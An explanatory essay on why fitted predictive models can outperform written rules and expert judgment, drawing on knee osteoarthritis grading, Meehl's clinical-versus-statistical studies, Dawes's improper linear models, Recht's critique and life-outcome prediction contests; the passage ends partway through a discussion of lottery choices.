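# Why predictive models can outperform explicit rules by finding unknown indicators, and the risks of relying on them

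## Explicit rules, predictive models and indicators

Doctors, judges, lenders and insurers have to estimate things they cannot observe directly, such as how far a disease has gone or whether a borrower will repay. They can follow a rule that people wrote in advance, or use a predictive model, which is a mathematical function fitted to records of past cases. Both approaches have been tried on X-rays of arthritic knees.

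An explicit rule is a decision procedure whose inputs and steps people set down beforehand. One example is the Kellgren-Lawrence scale, which dates from 1957 and which radiologists usually use to grade knee osteoarthritis, the wearing away of cartilage in the joint. *Classifications in Brief* (Kohn, Sassoon and Fernando, 2016) gives a common wording. Grade 0 means no narrowing of the gap between the bones and no reactive changes. Grade 1 means doubtful narrowing and possibly a slight bony lip at the edge of the joint. Grade 2 means definite osteophytes (bony spurs) and possible narrowing. Grade 3 means definite narrowing and some sclerosis (hardening of the bone). Grade 4 means large spurs, marked narrowing, severe sclerosis and deformed bone ends.

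Instead of writing explicit rules, developers can start from patient data. Researchers have taken tens of thousands of knee X-rays, paired each one with the pain score that the patient reported for that knee, and had a computer search for a function that predicts the score from the image. The researchers don't have to decide in advance which parts of the image matter. The resulting function is a predictive model, and the pain score is its label, the recorded outcome that the developers want it to predict. An indicator is any feature of a case that carries information about the outcome, whether or not it causes the outcome. Bone spurs are an indicator of knee pain, and so is a limp, although the pain causes the limp.

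The choice of label strongly affects which indicators a model learns to use. Alam, Mahi and colleagues (2026), in *KneeFS-Net*, fitted a model to the same kind of X-ray but used the radiologist's grade as the label. Such a model could help where trained readers are scarce, but it is fitted to agree with the scale, so finding something the scale leaves out doesn't improve its score. A model fitted to pain can predict pain correctly even when it disagrees with the scale.

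The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* makes the same distinction more generally. Software can carry out rules written by people, imitate people's past judgments, or apply a rule that an algorithm derived from outcomes. Only a rule derived from outcomes becomes more accurate by using an indicator that neither the written rules nor the experts used. Even then, the outcome the algorithm is trained to predict may differ from the one people care about. For example, police forces have records of arrests, but these are a poor measure of crime because many crimes never lead to an arrest.

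### Fitting and testing a classifier

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into classes. *A Few Useful Things to Know About Machine Learning* (Domingos, 2012) uses the example of a spam filter. For each word in the dictionary, the filter's input has a one if the email contains that word and a zero if it doesn't. The filter outputs "spam" or "not spam".

The procedure is much the same for emails, knees and loans. Developers collect a training set of n past cases, each a pair (x, y), where x is the input and y the label: say, 1 if the knee hurts badly and 0 if it does not. They choose a family of functions f with adjustable numbers inside, called weights. For any input, f(x) is a number between 0 and 1, which they read as the estimated probability of severe pain. They also choose a loss, a formula for how wrong the predictions are. A simple one is the average squared error:

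L = (1/n) × Σ (y − f(x))²

A prediction of 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum if the knee hurts and 0.81 if it doesn't. The computer starts with an initial set of weights, calculates the loss, slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that lowers it, and repeats the calculation and adjustment many times. No step checks why a given weight helps lower the loss. The developers pick a threshold to turn the resulting probability into a class.

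A low loss on the training set proves little about how a model will do on new cases, because a program that memorised the training cases would score perfectly on them. Domingos calls testing on the training data the most common mistake among beginners. He describes overfitting as producing a classifier that gets 100% of its training cases right but only 50% of new ones, when the same data could have produced one that got 75% of both. To guard against this, developers set some cases aside at the start and test the finished model on them. If one patient supplied several X-rays, all of them have to go in the same set, or the model may score well by recognising the patient.

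Test cases can also influence training in a less obvious way. A developer who tries a hundred settings and keeps the one that does best on the test set has, in effect, trained on the test set. Domingos compares this to picking a mutual fund. If 1,000 funds each have an even chance of beating the market in any year, one of them will quite likely beat it ten years in a row by luck. The usual remedy is to tune on a separate set of cases and use the test set only once, at the end.

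Even a clean held-out test is limited because its cases come from the same source as the training cases. External validation means testing on data from another place, time or population. Alam and colleagues report both kinds of test. They measured the model's agreement with the radiologists using quadratic weighted kappa, which equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The model scored 0.863 on held-out images from the American research collection that had supplied its training data. Without further training, it scored 0.803 on images from a hospital and 0.656 on images from a teleradiology service that drew on many centres. Its average error rose from about a third of a grade on the research images to about half a grade on the teleradiology images, which could not have been worked out from the held-out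 result alone.

### Chosen inputs and raw inputs

Many medical risk scores use a short list of inputs that people chose, such as age and blood pressure. A model fitted to these inputs may weight them in unexpected ways, or show that two of them matter mainly in combination. It cannot use a factor missing from the list, except to the extent that a listed input is correlated with it.

Hardly any single value in a raw input means much alone, whether it is one of the more than a million brightness values in a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image, a voltage in a heart trace or a letter in a doctor's note. The model has to form its own features, which are intermediate quantities that it computes from the raw values. In a convolutional neural network, the usual design for images, small grids of weights slide across the picture and give a high value wherever the local pattern matches the weights. Each further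 layer of grids slides across the values produced by the layer before it. The early grids tend to end up matching edges and textures, and the later ones match larger arrangements. The grids take on these roles as training adjusts their weights to lower the loss, without a programmer assigning them.

Knee grading went through this change about a decade ago. In *Quantifying Radiographic Knee Osteoarthritis Severity using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Antony, McGuinness and colleagues (2016) explain that earlier programs fed hand-engineered features, numerical descriptions of the image devised by programmers, into fairly simple classifiers. The researchers instead took networks already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and adjusted them on knee X-rays. These networks classified the knees significantly better. The label was still the radiologist's grade,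 so the study showed a better way to reproduce the grading scale but did not test whether the scale missed anything.

A drawback of a model that takes pixels is that it might rely on anything in the picture, including marks that have nothing to do with the knee. If a model takes only age and blood pressure, its user can at least list everything it might be relying on.

### What the scores mean

In a hypothetical example, a model estimates how likely each of 1,000 patients is to need a knee replacement within five years, and a clinic flags everyone above a chosen threshold. Five years later, the clinic counts how many patients needed one.

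| | Needed a replacement | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all patients who have the outcome, here 100 in 1,000, or 10%. Sensitivity is the share of those patients whom the model flagged, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The model also flagged 90 of the 900 patients who did not need surgery, a false alarm rate of 10%.

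A flagged patient will want to know the chance that the flag is right, which is 80 out of 170, or 47%. This chance depends heavily on the base rate. In a population where only 10 in 1,000 people will need surgery, the same model, with the same sensitivity and false alarm rate, would catch 8 of them and raise 99 false alarms, so a flag would be right about 7% of the time.

AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures how well a model ranks cases without fixing a threshold. For a randomly chosen pair of patients, one who needed surgery and one who did not, the AUC is the chance that the model gave the higher estimate to the one who needed it, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The table yields 90,000 such pairs. In 64,800 of them, only the patient who needed surgery is flagged, and in 23,400 both patients or neither are flagged. If the clinic kept only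 the flags and not the estimates, those 23,400 pairs would count as ties and the AUC would be 0.85.

AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients. Halving every estimate would leave the ranking and the AUC unchanged, but the probabilities would then be wrong. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes. Among patients with an estimate of 30%, for example, about 30 in 100 should turn out to need surgery. A model can be calibrated overall but miscalibrated within every group it serves. If it gave each of the 170 flagged patients an estimate of 47%, it would be calibrated for them as a whole. But if 100 of them came from one town, where 60 needed surgery, and 70 from another, where 20 did, the true rates would be 60% and 29%, and the estimate would be wrong in both towns.

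### Unspoken, unnoticed and unrecorded indicators

When people say that a model has "seen something the experts missed", they may mean several different things.

Experts may already use an indicator that they cannot describe. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi centred his theory of knowledge on this. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) observed that people recognise a familiar face at a glance, yet almost any description they can give would fit millions of others. The British police at the time had witnesses assemble a likeness from a slide file of 550 facial characteristics, and used the finished composite as only one clue among others. Polanyi thought diagnosis worked the same way, since students read about symptoms in textbooks but learn to recognise the disease at the bedside. A model that learns such an indicator can outperform a checklist without using any information that a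 good clinician lacks.

An unknown indicator is one that is present in the input but that nobody has identified. The model fitted to knee pain may have found one, since its output still predicted pain after its developers controlled for the radiologist's grade, and they could not name the features responsible. Those features may not be new, however, because a rule can also omit things that experts already know. Kohn and colleagues point out that a knee with lost cartilage but no bone spurs does not fit properly on the Kellgren-Lawrence scale. A model that beat the grade by detecting such knees would have exposed a gap in the rule that radiologists could have identified themselves.

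An unmeasured indicator is one that no recorded variable represents. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes a car insurer that knows the model and colour of an applicant's car. Bright red sports cars have more accidents, so the insurer charges their owners more, and an exceptionally skilled driver pays extra because of how other owners drive. Skill affects accidents, but the insurer's data doesn't include it. A model might still use a recorded variable that correlates with skill as a proxy. The insurer could also fit a recording device to the car, and the raw data would contain signs of skill, but the driver would lose some privacy.

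### Expert systems and the trouble with asking

In the 1970s, researchers tried to write down specialists' tacit knowledge as if-then rules that a computer could apply. The programs were called expert systems, and one of the best known was MYCIN, which advised doctors on infections and antibiotics. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter by MYCIN's developers, shows how one rule was entered in 1974. Under this rule, if the organism is a gram-negative rod, is anaerobic, came from the blood, and probably entered through the gut, then it is probably a Bacteroides, with a certainty of 9 out of 10. The program then printed its version of the rule for approval. Anyone could read, dispute or change such a rule.

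In *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979), eight specialists judged treatment choices for ten cases of meningitis, and MYCIN's choices earned a respectable acceptability rating of 65%. A perfect score was probably impossible, because specialists can disagree about the best treatment. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* reports that such disagreement was part of the reason an earlier trial on blood infections was hard to interpret.

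Getting the rules from the experts was the slow part. An expert told a "knowledge engineer" what to add, the engineer changed the program and reran old cases, the two discussed any errors, and the expert tried new cases until another error appeared and the process started again. *Knowledge Engineering* describes this loop as one of the key problems in building an expert system. Some experts also needed to see similar rules when writing a new one, largely because they found it hard to assign a certainty to a rule on its own. The developers had assumed that an expert could write each rule independently.

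*First generation expert systems* (1988), a review, found that builders were often inclined to overvalue textbooks and experts' own accounts of how they solve problems. Polanyi gave reasons to doubt such accounts. A cyclist can hold an entirely mistaken theory of how he keeps his balance and still ride. Polanyi also cited experiments in which people saw nonsense syllables, some of which were accompanied by an electric shock. The subjects began to anticipate the shock at the right syllables, but named the wrong ones when questioned. He later summarised the idea in *The Tacit Dimension* as "we can know more than we can tell". *Learning Linear Causal Models*, a textbook treatment of this "knowledge bottleneck", gives the common example of chess, noting that every serious chess program had human advisers but no good one relied mainly on rules drawn from them.

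Written rules have this problem too. Kellgren and Lawrence named their grades, listed the signs of osteoarthritis and supplied standard X-rays for comparison but, as Kohn and colleagues report, never specified which signs belonged to which grade. Later researchers supplied their own criteria, and a survey of studies from 1966 to 2006 found five different descriptions of the scale. Readers still have to decide what counts as "doubtful" on an X-ray, and agreement between them has ranged from 0.51 to 0.89 across studies, where 1 would be perfect.

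Developers eventually began asking experts for labels instead of rules. A radiologist who cannot explain how she recognises a diseased joint can still mark which X-rays show one, and an algorithm can then search for a function that reproduces her marks. If the label is an outcome, such as reported pain, her marks are unnecessary. Polanyi's argument helps explain why a model might match an expert where a written rule cannot, but it gives no reason to think that a model could outperform the expert. To do that, the model must either make better use of the known signs or use a sign that the expert does not.

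A model fitted to past cases can use indicators that no expert has listed, so it may help most where nobody can write a good rule. This is also a risk, because the people who rely on the model may not know what those indicators are, and an indicator that predicts well in one group of people may mean something else in another.

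## Three different reasons a model can beat a rule or an expert

A model may predict knee pain better than a radiologist who looks at the same X-rays for any of three reasons. It may be more consistent. The radiologist might grade a film 2 on Monday and the same film 3 on Friday, while a fixed function gives identical films identical scores. The model may also weight the known signs better. Perhaps a narrowed joint is a stronger sign of pain than bone spurs are, or spurs matter mainly when the joint has narrowed too (an interaction, in statistical terms). Or the model may use an indicator that nobody had listed, such as a pattern in the bone.

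A model can outscore the radiologist by being more consistent or by weighting indicators better, without using any information the radiologist lacks. A higher score alone is therefore not evidence that the model has found an unlisted indicator. Psychologists have compared experts with formulas for about a century, and the formulas usually match or beat the experts. Most of those formulas used short lists of indicators that people had chosen, so the results are good evidence that consistency and weighting help, but very weak evidence that models find new indicators.

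### Clinicians against formulas

The American psychologist Paul Meehl brought the question to wide attention in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. In "clinical" prediction, a person weighs the evidence in their head, while in "statistical" or "mechanical" prediction, a formula or table combines it. Meehl, who was a psychotherapist himself, thought that clinicians had some powers that nothing else could practically duplicate, because they are organisms like their clients, but that straight prediction was a poor way to show them.

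The earliest comparison dates from 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess used the records of 3,000 people paroled from Illinois prisons to count how many of 21 factors, such as type of offence and previous employment, were in each person's favour. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, reports that only one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors reoffended, compared with 19 of the 25 with fewer than five. Prison psychiatrists predicted success on parole about as well as the tally did, but they were generally worse at predicting failure and left many cases undecided.

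In a 1943 study, college counsellors predicted first-year grades from test scores, school records, a personality inventory, an eight-page form and an interview, while a formula used only an aptitude score and the student's high school record. The formula predicted women's grades as well as the counsellors did and men's grades better, according to Grove and Meehl (1996) in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. By 1954, Meehl had found about 20 such comparisons. He judged that the formula did at least as well as the clinicians in all but one, and a later correction made that one a tie. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reached the same conclusion in *Science* in 1989.

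*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of health and human behaviour. Mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. They were clearly more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while clinicians were clearly more accurate in 6% to 16%.

These shares are percentages of studies, not of patients. Some studies had reported a hit rate, the share of predictions that were right, and others the correlation between predictions and outcomes, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The researchers converted these results to a common scale, took each study's median difference between the two methods, and counted a difference of at least 0.1 on that scale as a clear win. Grove and Meehl translate this as a hit rate of 60% against 50%, or a correlation of 0.57 against 0.50.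 Near the top of the range, 0.1 is a smaller gap in hit rates, roughly 95% against 90%. Recht gives the threshold as about five percentage points, which is accurate only for hit rates that high.

By this standard, 64 of the 136 studies (47%) favoured the formula, 64 were ties and 8 favoured the clinician. In the analysis where the formula clearly won only 33% of the studies, at least half must have been ties, since clinicians never won more than 16%. The 10% average advantage combines wins, ties and losses, so it shouldn't be read as a forecast for any particular task. Grove and Meehl would count a tie in favour of the formula because it is generally cheaper to use. That is a reasonable argument for using it, but a tie doesn't show that it is more accurate.

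A 2006 meta-analysis by Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues compared the accuracy of mental health practitioners with that of statistical methods. Across 92 effect sizes (measured differences in accuracy) from 67 studies, the statistical methods were somewhat more accurate overall. In the most stringent sample, of 48 effect sizes, their advantage was 13%. Recht reports that 52% of those 48 favoured the statistical method, 38% were about equal and 10% favoured the clinician.

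The record is less impressive for rules that help doctors diagnose disease. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) found few studies, in which the rules were rarely better than doctors' judgment. Generally, whichever method ruled out disease in more patients also missed more real cases. The difference probably came from where each method set its threshold rather than from a better ability to tell sick patients from healthy ones.

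The design of the larger meta-analysis narrows down why formulas outperform clinicians. Grove and colleagues included a study only if the clinician and the formula had the same information, or if one had everything the other had and more. The formula never had more information than the clinician, and in most studies it had less. So when the formula did better, it used only facts the clinician also had.

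### Why crude weights do nearly as well

Researchers can separate the benefit of consistency from the benefit of good weights by fitting a formula to an expert's past predictions, ignoring what happened to the patients. The formula reproduces the expert's typical weighting but applies it the same way every time.

In a 1970 study, Goldberg built a model of each of 29 clinical psychologists' judgments, which they had made by using personality test scores to classify 861 patients as neurotic or psychotic. According to *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979), the models beat 26 of the 29 psychologists they copied. Dawes knew of one published exception, in which loan officers predicted bankruptcies, but the models won there too when Goldberg put the financial ratios on a better scale. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann later pooled studies of this kind and found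 that the models did even better after a correction for measurement error.

To test whether the copies succeeded because the judges had chosen good weights, Dawes and a colleague, Corrigan, replaced those weights with random ones. They kept only the signs, which determine whether more of an indicator raises or lowers the prediction, and built 10,000 formulas for each set of data. They also tried giving every indicator the same weight. The table shows the average correlation between predictions and outcomes in four of the examples Dawes reports.

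| Prediction | Judges | Copies of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to outcomes, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Student grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings, Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

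Random weights did about as well as the copies or better, so the judges' particular weights added little. In a fifth example, an artificial task in which people estimated the value of ellipses, random weights did only as well as the judges, but equal weights still did much better.

A hypothetical calculation shows why the exact weights matter so little. Take two indicators on a common scale, uncorrelated with each other, whose correlations with the outcome are 0.4 and 0.3. The best possible weights give a formula whose correlation with the outcome is √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.50. Equal weights give (0.4 + 0.3)/√2 = 0.495. But if the equal-weight formula counts the weaker indicator in the wrong direction, the correlation falls to (0.4 − 0.3)/√2 = 0.07. Getting the signs right therefore matters much more than finding the best weights. Dawes describes the problem as having a "flat maximum", meaning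 that any weights near the best ones give almost the same output.

Equal weights can predict new cases better than fitted weights, because fitted weights partly reflect accidents of the sample, which is overfitting. Dawes estimates that fitting needs roughly 15 or 20 past cases per indicator before it beats equal weighting. The study of student grades had 90 students and 10 indicators, or nine students per indicator, and equal weights predicted better. Goldberg's study had 861 patients and 11 test scores, or about 78 patients per score, and fitted weights predicted much better.

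Equal weights do badly if one indicator is much stronger than the others. With correlations of 0.5 and 0.1 in the example above, the best weights would give a correlation of 0.51 and equal weights 0.42. The indicators also have to be on a common scale. If a university added an exam score in the hundreds to a grade average out of four, the grade average would hardly count. This may partly explain why Grove and Meehl found that unweighted sums of raw scores did worse than fitted linear formulas across the studies they pooled.

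There is less evidence that interactions help. Formulas that allowed for them did better on average in the same meta-analysis, but almost all of the difference came from one very large study by Goldberg. Without that study, the gain in hit rate was about two percentage points.

### Experts still chose the indicators

An equal-weight formula is itself an explicit rule. Someone lists the indicators, decides whether each one raises or lowers the prediction, and adds them up. Burgess's parole tally was such a rule, using factors that expert opinion had marked as favourable or unfavourable. The meta-analyses count these tallies as mechanical prediction, along with fitted models, so a good part of this literature supports using rules over intuition without showing that models outperform rules.

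In the bankruptcy study, for example, 43 loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would fail within three years, and on average they classified 74% correctly. In other studies of the same task, fitted linear models classified about 78% of new cases correctly. The ratio of a firm's assets to its liabilities, used alone, classified 80% correctly. The philosophers Bishop and Trout argue that experts should sometimes replace their own judgment with a formula that a smart eight-year-old could calculate, though they add that discovering the formula takes some expertise.

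Dawes thought that experts' real skill was knowing what to look for. He cites a 1972 study by Einhorn of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, all of whom eventually died. Expert doctors coded features of the patients' biopsies and then rated the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings had practically no correlation with how long the patients survived, but the features did predict survival when a regression combined them. The doctors had noticed the right features but failed to combine them well, and the formula needed their observations to work.

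Similarly, a model might beat the Kellgren-Lawrence grade at predicting knee pain just by weighting spurs, narrowing and hardened bone better, or by measuring the narrowing in millimetres. A harder test would compare the model with the best formula researchers can fit to the known signs, each measured separately and finely. If the model still predicted pain better, it would be much more likely that it was using an unlisted indicator.

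### The broken leg

Sometimes the person has every fact the formula has and also knows something decisive that it leaves out. Meehl himself gave the best-known example. A sociologist's formula for cinema-going gives a certain professor an 84% chance of seeing a film on Friday. Then she learns that he broke his thigh bone a few days ago and is in a hip cast, so she should obviously ignore the formula. Its developers left out broken legs because they are rare, but there are many kinds of rare facts, and together they might affect a sizeable minority of cases.

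Grove and Meehl reply that a clinician and a formula can differ in accuracy only because of the cases where the clinician overrides the formula. If the prediction is yes or no, exactly one of them is right in each of those cases. A clinician who overrides the formula in 200 of 1,000 cases and is right in 120 of them makes 40 more correct predictions than the formula. Since clinicians are hardly ever more accurate than the formula in the studies, their overrides can't usually be right more than half the time.

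People are bad at noticing this, because they remember the errors they prevented and forget the ones they caused. Dawes saw a veterans' hospital stop using Goldberg's formula for telling neurosis from psychosis because it made obvious errors, although he knew of no clinician who had done better. Showing experts the formula's answer doesn't necessarily help. *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004), a set of research notes, describes formulas outperforming experts who had seen the statistical results, apparently because the experts trusted their own judgment too much.

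But the arithmetic applies only to all the overrides taken together. Many of them involve no broken leg, and the clinician has just weighed the same facts differently or inconsistently. Suppose she is right in only 80 of her 200 overrides, and so finishes 40 behind the formula. She might still have been right in 18 of the 20 overrides that involved real broken legs, and in only 62 of the other 180. If she had overridden the formula only in those 20 cases, she would have beaten it by 16.

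Grove and Meehl say at one point that the studies prove broken-leg overrides are mostly wrong, but a page later they concede that some good overrides could be hidden among a larger number of bad ones. In 1996 they knew of no study that had tested this. They advised that, if research confirmed it, clinicians should override the formula only occasionally and in clear-cut cases.

The hip cast is a good reason to override because it is nearly certain that the professor's leg is broken and that a man in a hip cast will stay at home. Similarly, a doctor who learns that the laboratory mixed up two blood samples should disregard any risk score based on them. A parole board's feeling that a prisoner has reformed is a weaker reason, because the board may be wrong about whether he has changed and how that will affect his behaviour. Grove and colleagues found that clinicians did relatively worse when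 the evidence included an interview, even though interviews should be a good way to discover facts like the broken leg.

### Recht's "rigged game"

The computer scientist Benjamin Recht accepts the evidence but thinks the terms of the contest nearly guaranteed the result. Meehl asked about problems with a few possible outcomes and fixed, machine-readable data, and he judged both sides by their average success over many cases. Recht calls this a rigged game and supports the charge with a short derivation.

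Let x be the recorded information about a person and p(x) the predicted probability of the outcome. Everyone with the same x has to receive the same prediction. Among N people, let n_x be the number with a particular x, and let q_x be the share of those people for whom the outcome happened. With squared error as the score, the average is

average error = Σ (n_x / N) × [q_x (1 − p(x))² + (1 − q_x) p(x)²]

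where the sum runs over every value of x. The bracket is equal to q_x(1 − q_x) + (p(x) − q_x)², which is smallest when p(x) = q_x. The best prediction for each person is therefore the rate among people with the same record. A different score may change the best prediction, but that prediction will still depend only on the score and on q_x. Recht calls this "metrical determinism": by choosing the measure, people have already chosen the best procedure. Nobody knows q_x for future cases, but past rates are a sensible estimate if the future resembles the past.

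The same algebra shows how much error inconsistency adds. In a group where 70% have the outcome, predicting 70% for everyone gives an average squared error of 0.21. A judge who answers either 50% or 90% at random also averages 70%, but her error is 0.25, the same as if she had answered 50% every time.

Recht's conclusion that statistical rules are more accurate than clinical intuition "almost by definition" seems too strong. The derivation identifies the best possible use of x. It doesn't show that a real formula, fitted to a few hundred cases, gets close to that optimum, or that a clinician couldn't get closer. It also assumes that the formula and the clinician both use only x, but in most of the studies the clinicians had extra information. An ideal clinician with more information would have done at least as well as an ideal formula, so the definitions didn't determine who would win, and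 the clinicians still mostly lost or tied. Dawes's random weights are also a problem for Recht's argument, because they usually beat the judges even though nobody had chosen them to maximise any score. The scoring explains why a formula can do well, but explaining why people do so much worse than they could also requires the evidence that they combine information badly and inconsistently.

Judging by averages is also less arbitrary than the word "rigged" implies. The psychologist Gordon Allport objected in 1942 that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that a particular one has an 80% chance of doing so, because he is either certain to reoffend or certain not to. Grove and Meehl answer with the example of a prisoner who has to play Russian roulette and can choose between two revolvers, one with five of its six chambers loaded and the other with only one. Even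 if he plays only once, he should care a great deal which revolver he picks.

Recht's criticism is stronger when applied to the choice of what to score. An average includes only recorded outcomes and quantified costs, but he points out that doctors and judges often consider other benefits. For example, scoring a parole formula on reoffending leaves out the benefit of returning a father to his children. Recht also notes that a person affected by a decision cares more about their own case than about the average. In *The Irrational Decision*, Recht (2026) extends this argument by tracing how people came to treat every decision as a statistical question of risk.

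He also warns that populations change faster than people update their formulas, and that medical risk scores may stay the same for decades. Grove and Meehl reply that clinicians also make mistakes when the world changes, and that an institution can recheck a formula. They are right, but a formula can go out of date if nobody rechecks it.

Recht's derivation implies that adding information to x can never make the best achievable score worse, because a function doesn't have to use all of its inputs. In principle, then, a model that receives the whole X-ray could do better than any formula over a list of signs. But the derivation relies on counting outcomes among people with the same x, which soon becomes impossible as x grows. Ten yes-or-no indicators already produce 1,024 combinations, and no two patients have X-rays that match in every pixel. An image model therefore has to group different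 pictures by some similarity, and the derivation doesn't guarantee that this similarity will still matter in the next patient.

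## The argument from unknown indicators, premise by premise

Recht's derivation leaves room for a model that takes in a whole X-ray to beat any formula over a list of signs, but it gives no reason to expect that one will. The case for expecting it has four premises:

1. The outcome leaves traces in data that people can collect.
2. People do not know all of these traces, so no rule they write can use them.
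3. A learning algorithm needs only labelled cases, not a list of traces.
4. If the resulting model succeeds on new cases, it has found some of the traces.

The conclusion is that a model adds most where people's list of indicators is poorest.

This version of the argument is a reconstruction, because writers usually defend only parts of it. *From Predictive Algorithms to Automatic Generation of Anomalies*, by the economists Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), argues that algorithms can find predictive signals that researchers have overlooked. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) argues that a learning algorithm doesn't need a list of indicators. Given enough data, a flexible algorithm can learn to predict how much money people would accept in place of a lottery ticket, even if its developers know nothing about attitudes to risk.

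The conclusion doesn't quite follow even if all four premises are true. A list of indicators can be poor because people have overlooked the traces, or because there are hardly any to find. For example, nobody has good indicators for winning the lottery, and a model wouldn't find better ones.

### Outcomes that leave few traces

Many events in people's lives are harder to predict than one might expect. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams tried to predict how American families were doing when their child was 15. The data came from a long-running study of children born in large cities around 2000. The teams had 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, which researchers had collected between the child's birth and age 9 by interviewing parents,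 teachers and the child, testing the child and visiting the home.

The teams had to predict six outcomes: the child's grades, the child's grit, the household's material hardship, whether the family had been evicted, whether the main carer had lost a job, and whether the main carer had taken part in job training. The organisers gave the teams the outcomes for half of the families and scored the final entries on other families, whose outcomes no team had seen.

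The score was R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than giving every family the training average. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 still leaves 80% of the squared error. A regression on four variables an expert had picked did nearly as well as the best entries and beat many of the others. It used the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, plus the outcome itself, or something close to it, when the child was 9. The entries' predictions were also closer to each other than the best ones were to the actual outcomes, so another method would probably not have helped much.

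To find out what had gone wrong, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families about the children's grades. They split the expected error of a prediction in much the same way as Recht's formula does:

expected squared error = E[Var(Y | x)] + E[(f(x) − E(Y | x))²]

Here Y is the outcome, and E(Y | x) is the average outcome among everyone with the same recorded data x. The variance term measures how much outcomes differ among people with identical records. Lundberg and colleagues call it irreducible error, because no algorithm can lower it without different data. The remaining term, learning error, measures how far the model's prediction is from E(Y | x).

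The data did not record some of the events in the children's lives. Bella's father died after the researchers had collected the last of the predictors, her mother became depressed, and Bella began to struggle at school. Charles had a predicted grade average of 3.15 out of 4 but reported 1.75, for a term in which he attended online school from the basement and often played video games there. In other cases, the survey recorded the child's circumstances, but only crudely. At age 9, Hennessey told the interviewers that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest answer available. Her mother sometimes threw her out of the house or called the police. The model predicted an average of 2.71 for her, and she reported 1.25.

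The researchers chose many of the children because the best model got their grades badly wrong, so the interviews can't show how common each problem is. They also looked for a few extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions, and found none.

Chance also limits prediction, and for births researchers can estimate that limit. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports a contest in which 147 researchers predicted which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years. The best model based on survey data identified 66% of the people who had a child (its sensitivity), and 91% of its positive predictions were correct (its precision). The contest used the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of these two figures, and the model scored 0.76.

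The researchers then simulated a population in which births depended only on age, partnership, the intention to have a child, and chance in conceiving, pregnancy loss and failed contraception. A model given age, partnership and intention scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on the simulated survey, depending on how many births the researchers attributed to failed contraception. The real ceiling is probably lower, because the simulated people never changed their minds or separated. The premise that outcomes leave traces is therefore largely true of births but only weakly true of evictions and job losses, at least when predicted six years ahead.

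### What people already know

Experts may know of a trace that a rule leaves out, like the arthritic knee with no bone spurs that doesn't fit the Kellgren-Lawrence scale. A known trace can also be missing from the data. In the Dutch contest, some teams used government registers instead of the survey. The registers had training data on about 4 million people, covering population, taxes, jobs, benefits, education and housing, but not intentions about having children. The best register-based model scored 0.59. A regression that used only the intentions people stated in the survey scored 0.64, even though the survey had fewer than 1,000 people with known outcomes for training.

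Those two F1 scores aren't strictly comparable, because births were more common in the survey sample than in the registers, which raises the score. But when Sivak and colleagues tested the best model of each kind on the same people, the survey-based model still had the smaller error. Much of its advantage came from questions about whether people intended to have a baby, which demographers already knew to ask. Only 38% of the entries using the survey data beat the regression based on intentions.

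This case also counts against the claim that no written rule can use a trace that people haven't identified. Someone who says they plan to have a child soon has presumably thought about their relationship, their money and much else that no researcher wrote down. A rule based on that answer uses all of this indirectly.

Still, researchers do overlook patterns, even in well-studied fields. Mullainathan and Rambachan looked for them in choices between lotteries. Economists' standard account, expected utility theory, says that people weight the value of each prize by its probability and choose the option with the highest total. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais challenged it with two choices. The first is between $1 million for certain and a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of $1 million and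 a 10% chance of $5 million. Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second. The theory rules this out, because both choices depend on whether an 11% chance of $1 million is better than a 10% chance of $5 million.

Mullainathan and Rambachan trained a neural network on people's choices from nearly 10,000 lottery menus, and it predicted choices on other menus better than the known theories. They then used a computer to search for small sets of menus on which the network's predictions contradicted expected utility theory. They found examples like Allais's, as well as kinds that, to their knowledge, nobody had published. When they offered new participants some of these choices for real money, people violated the theory about as often as they do in Allais's example.

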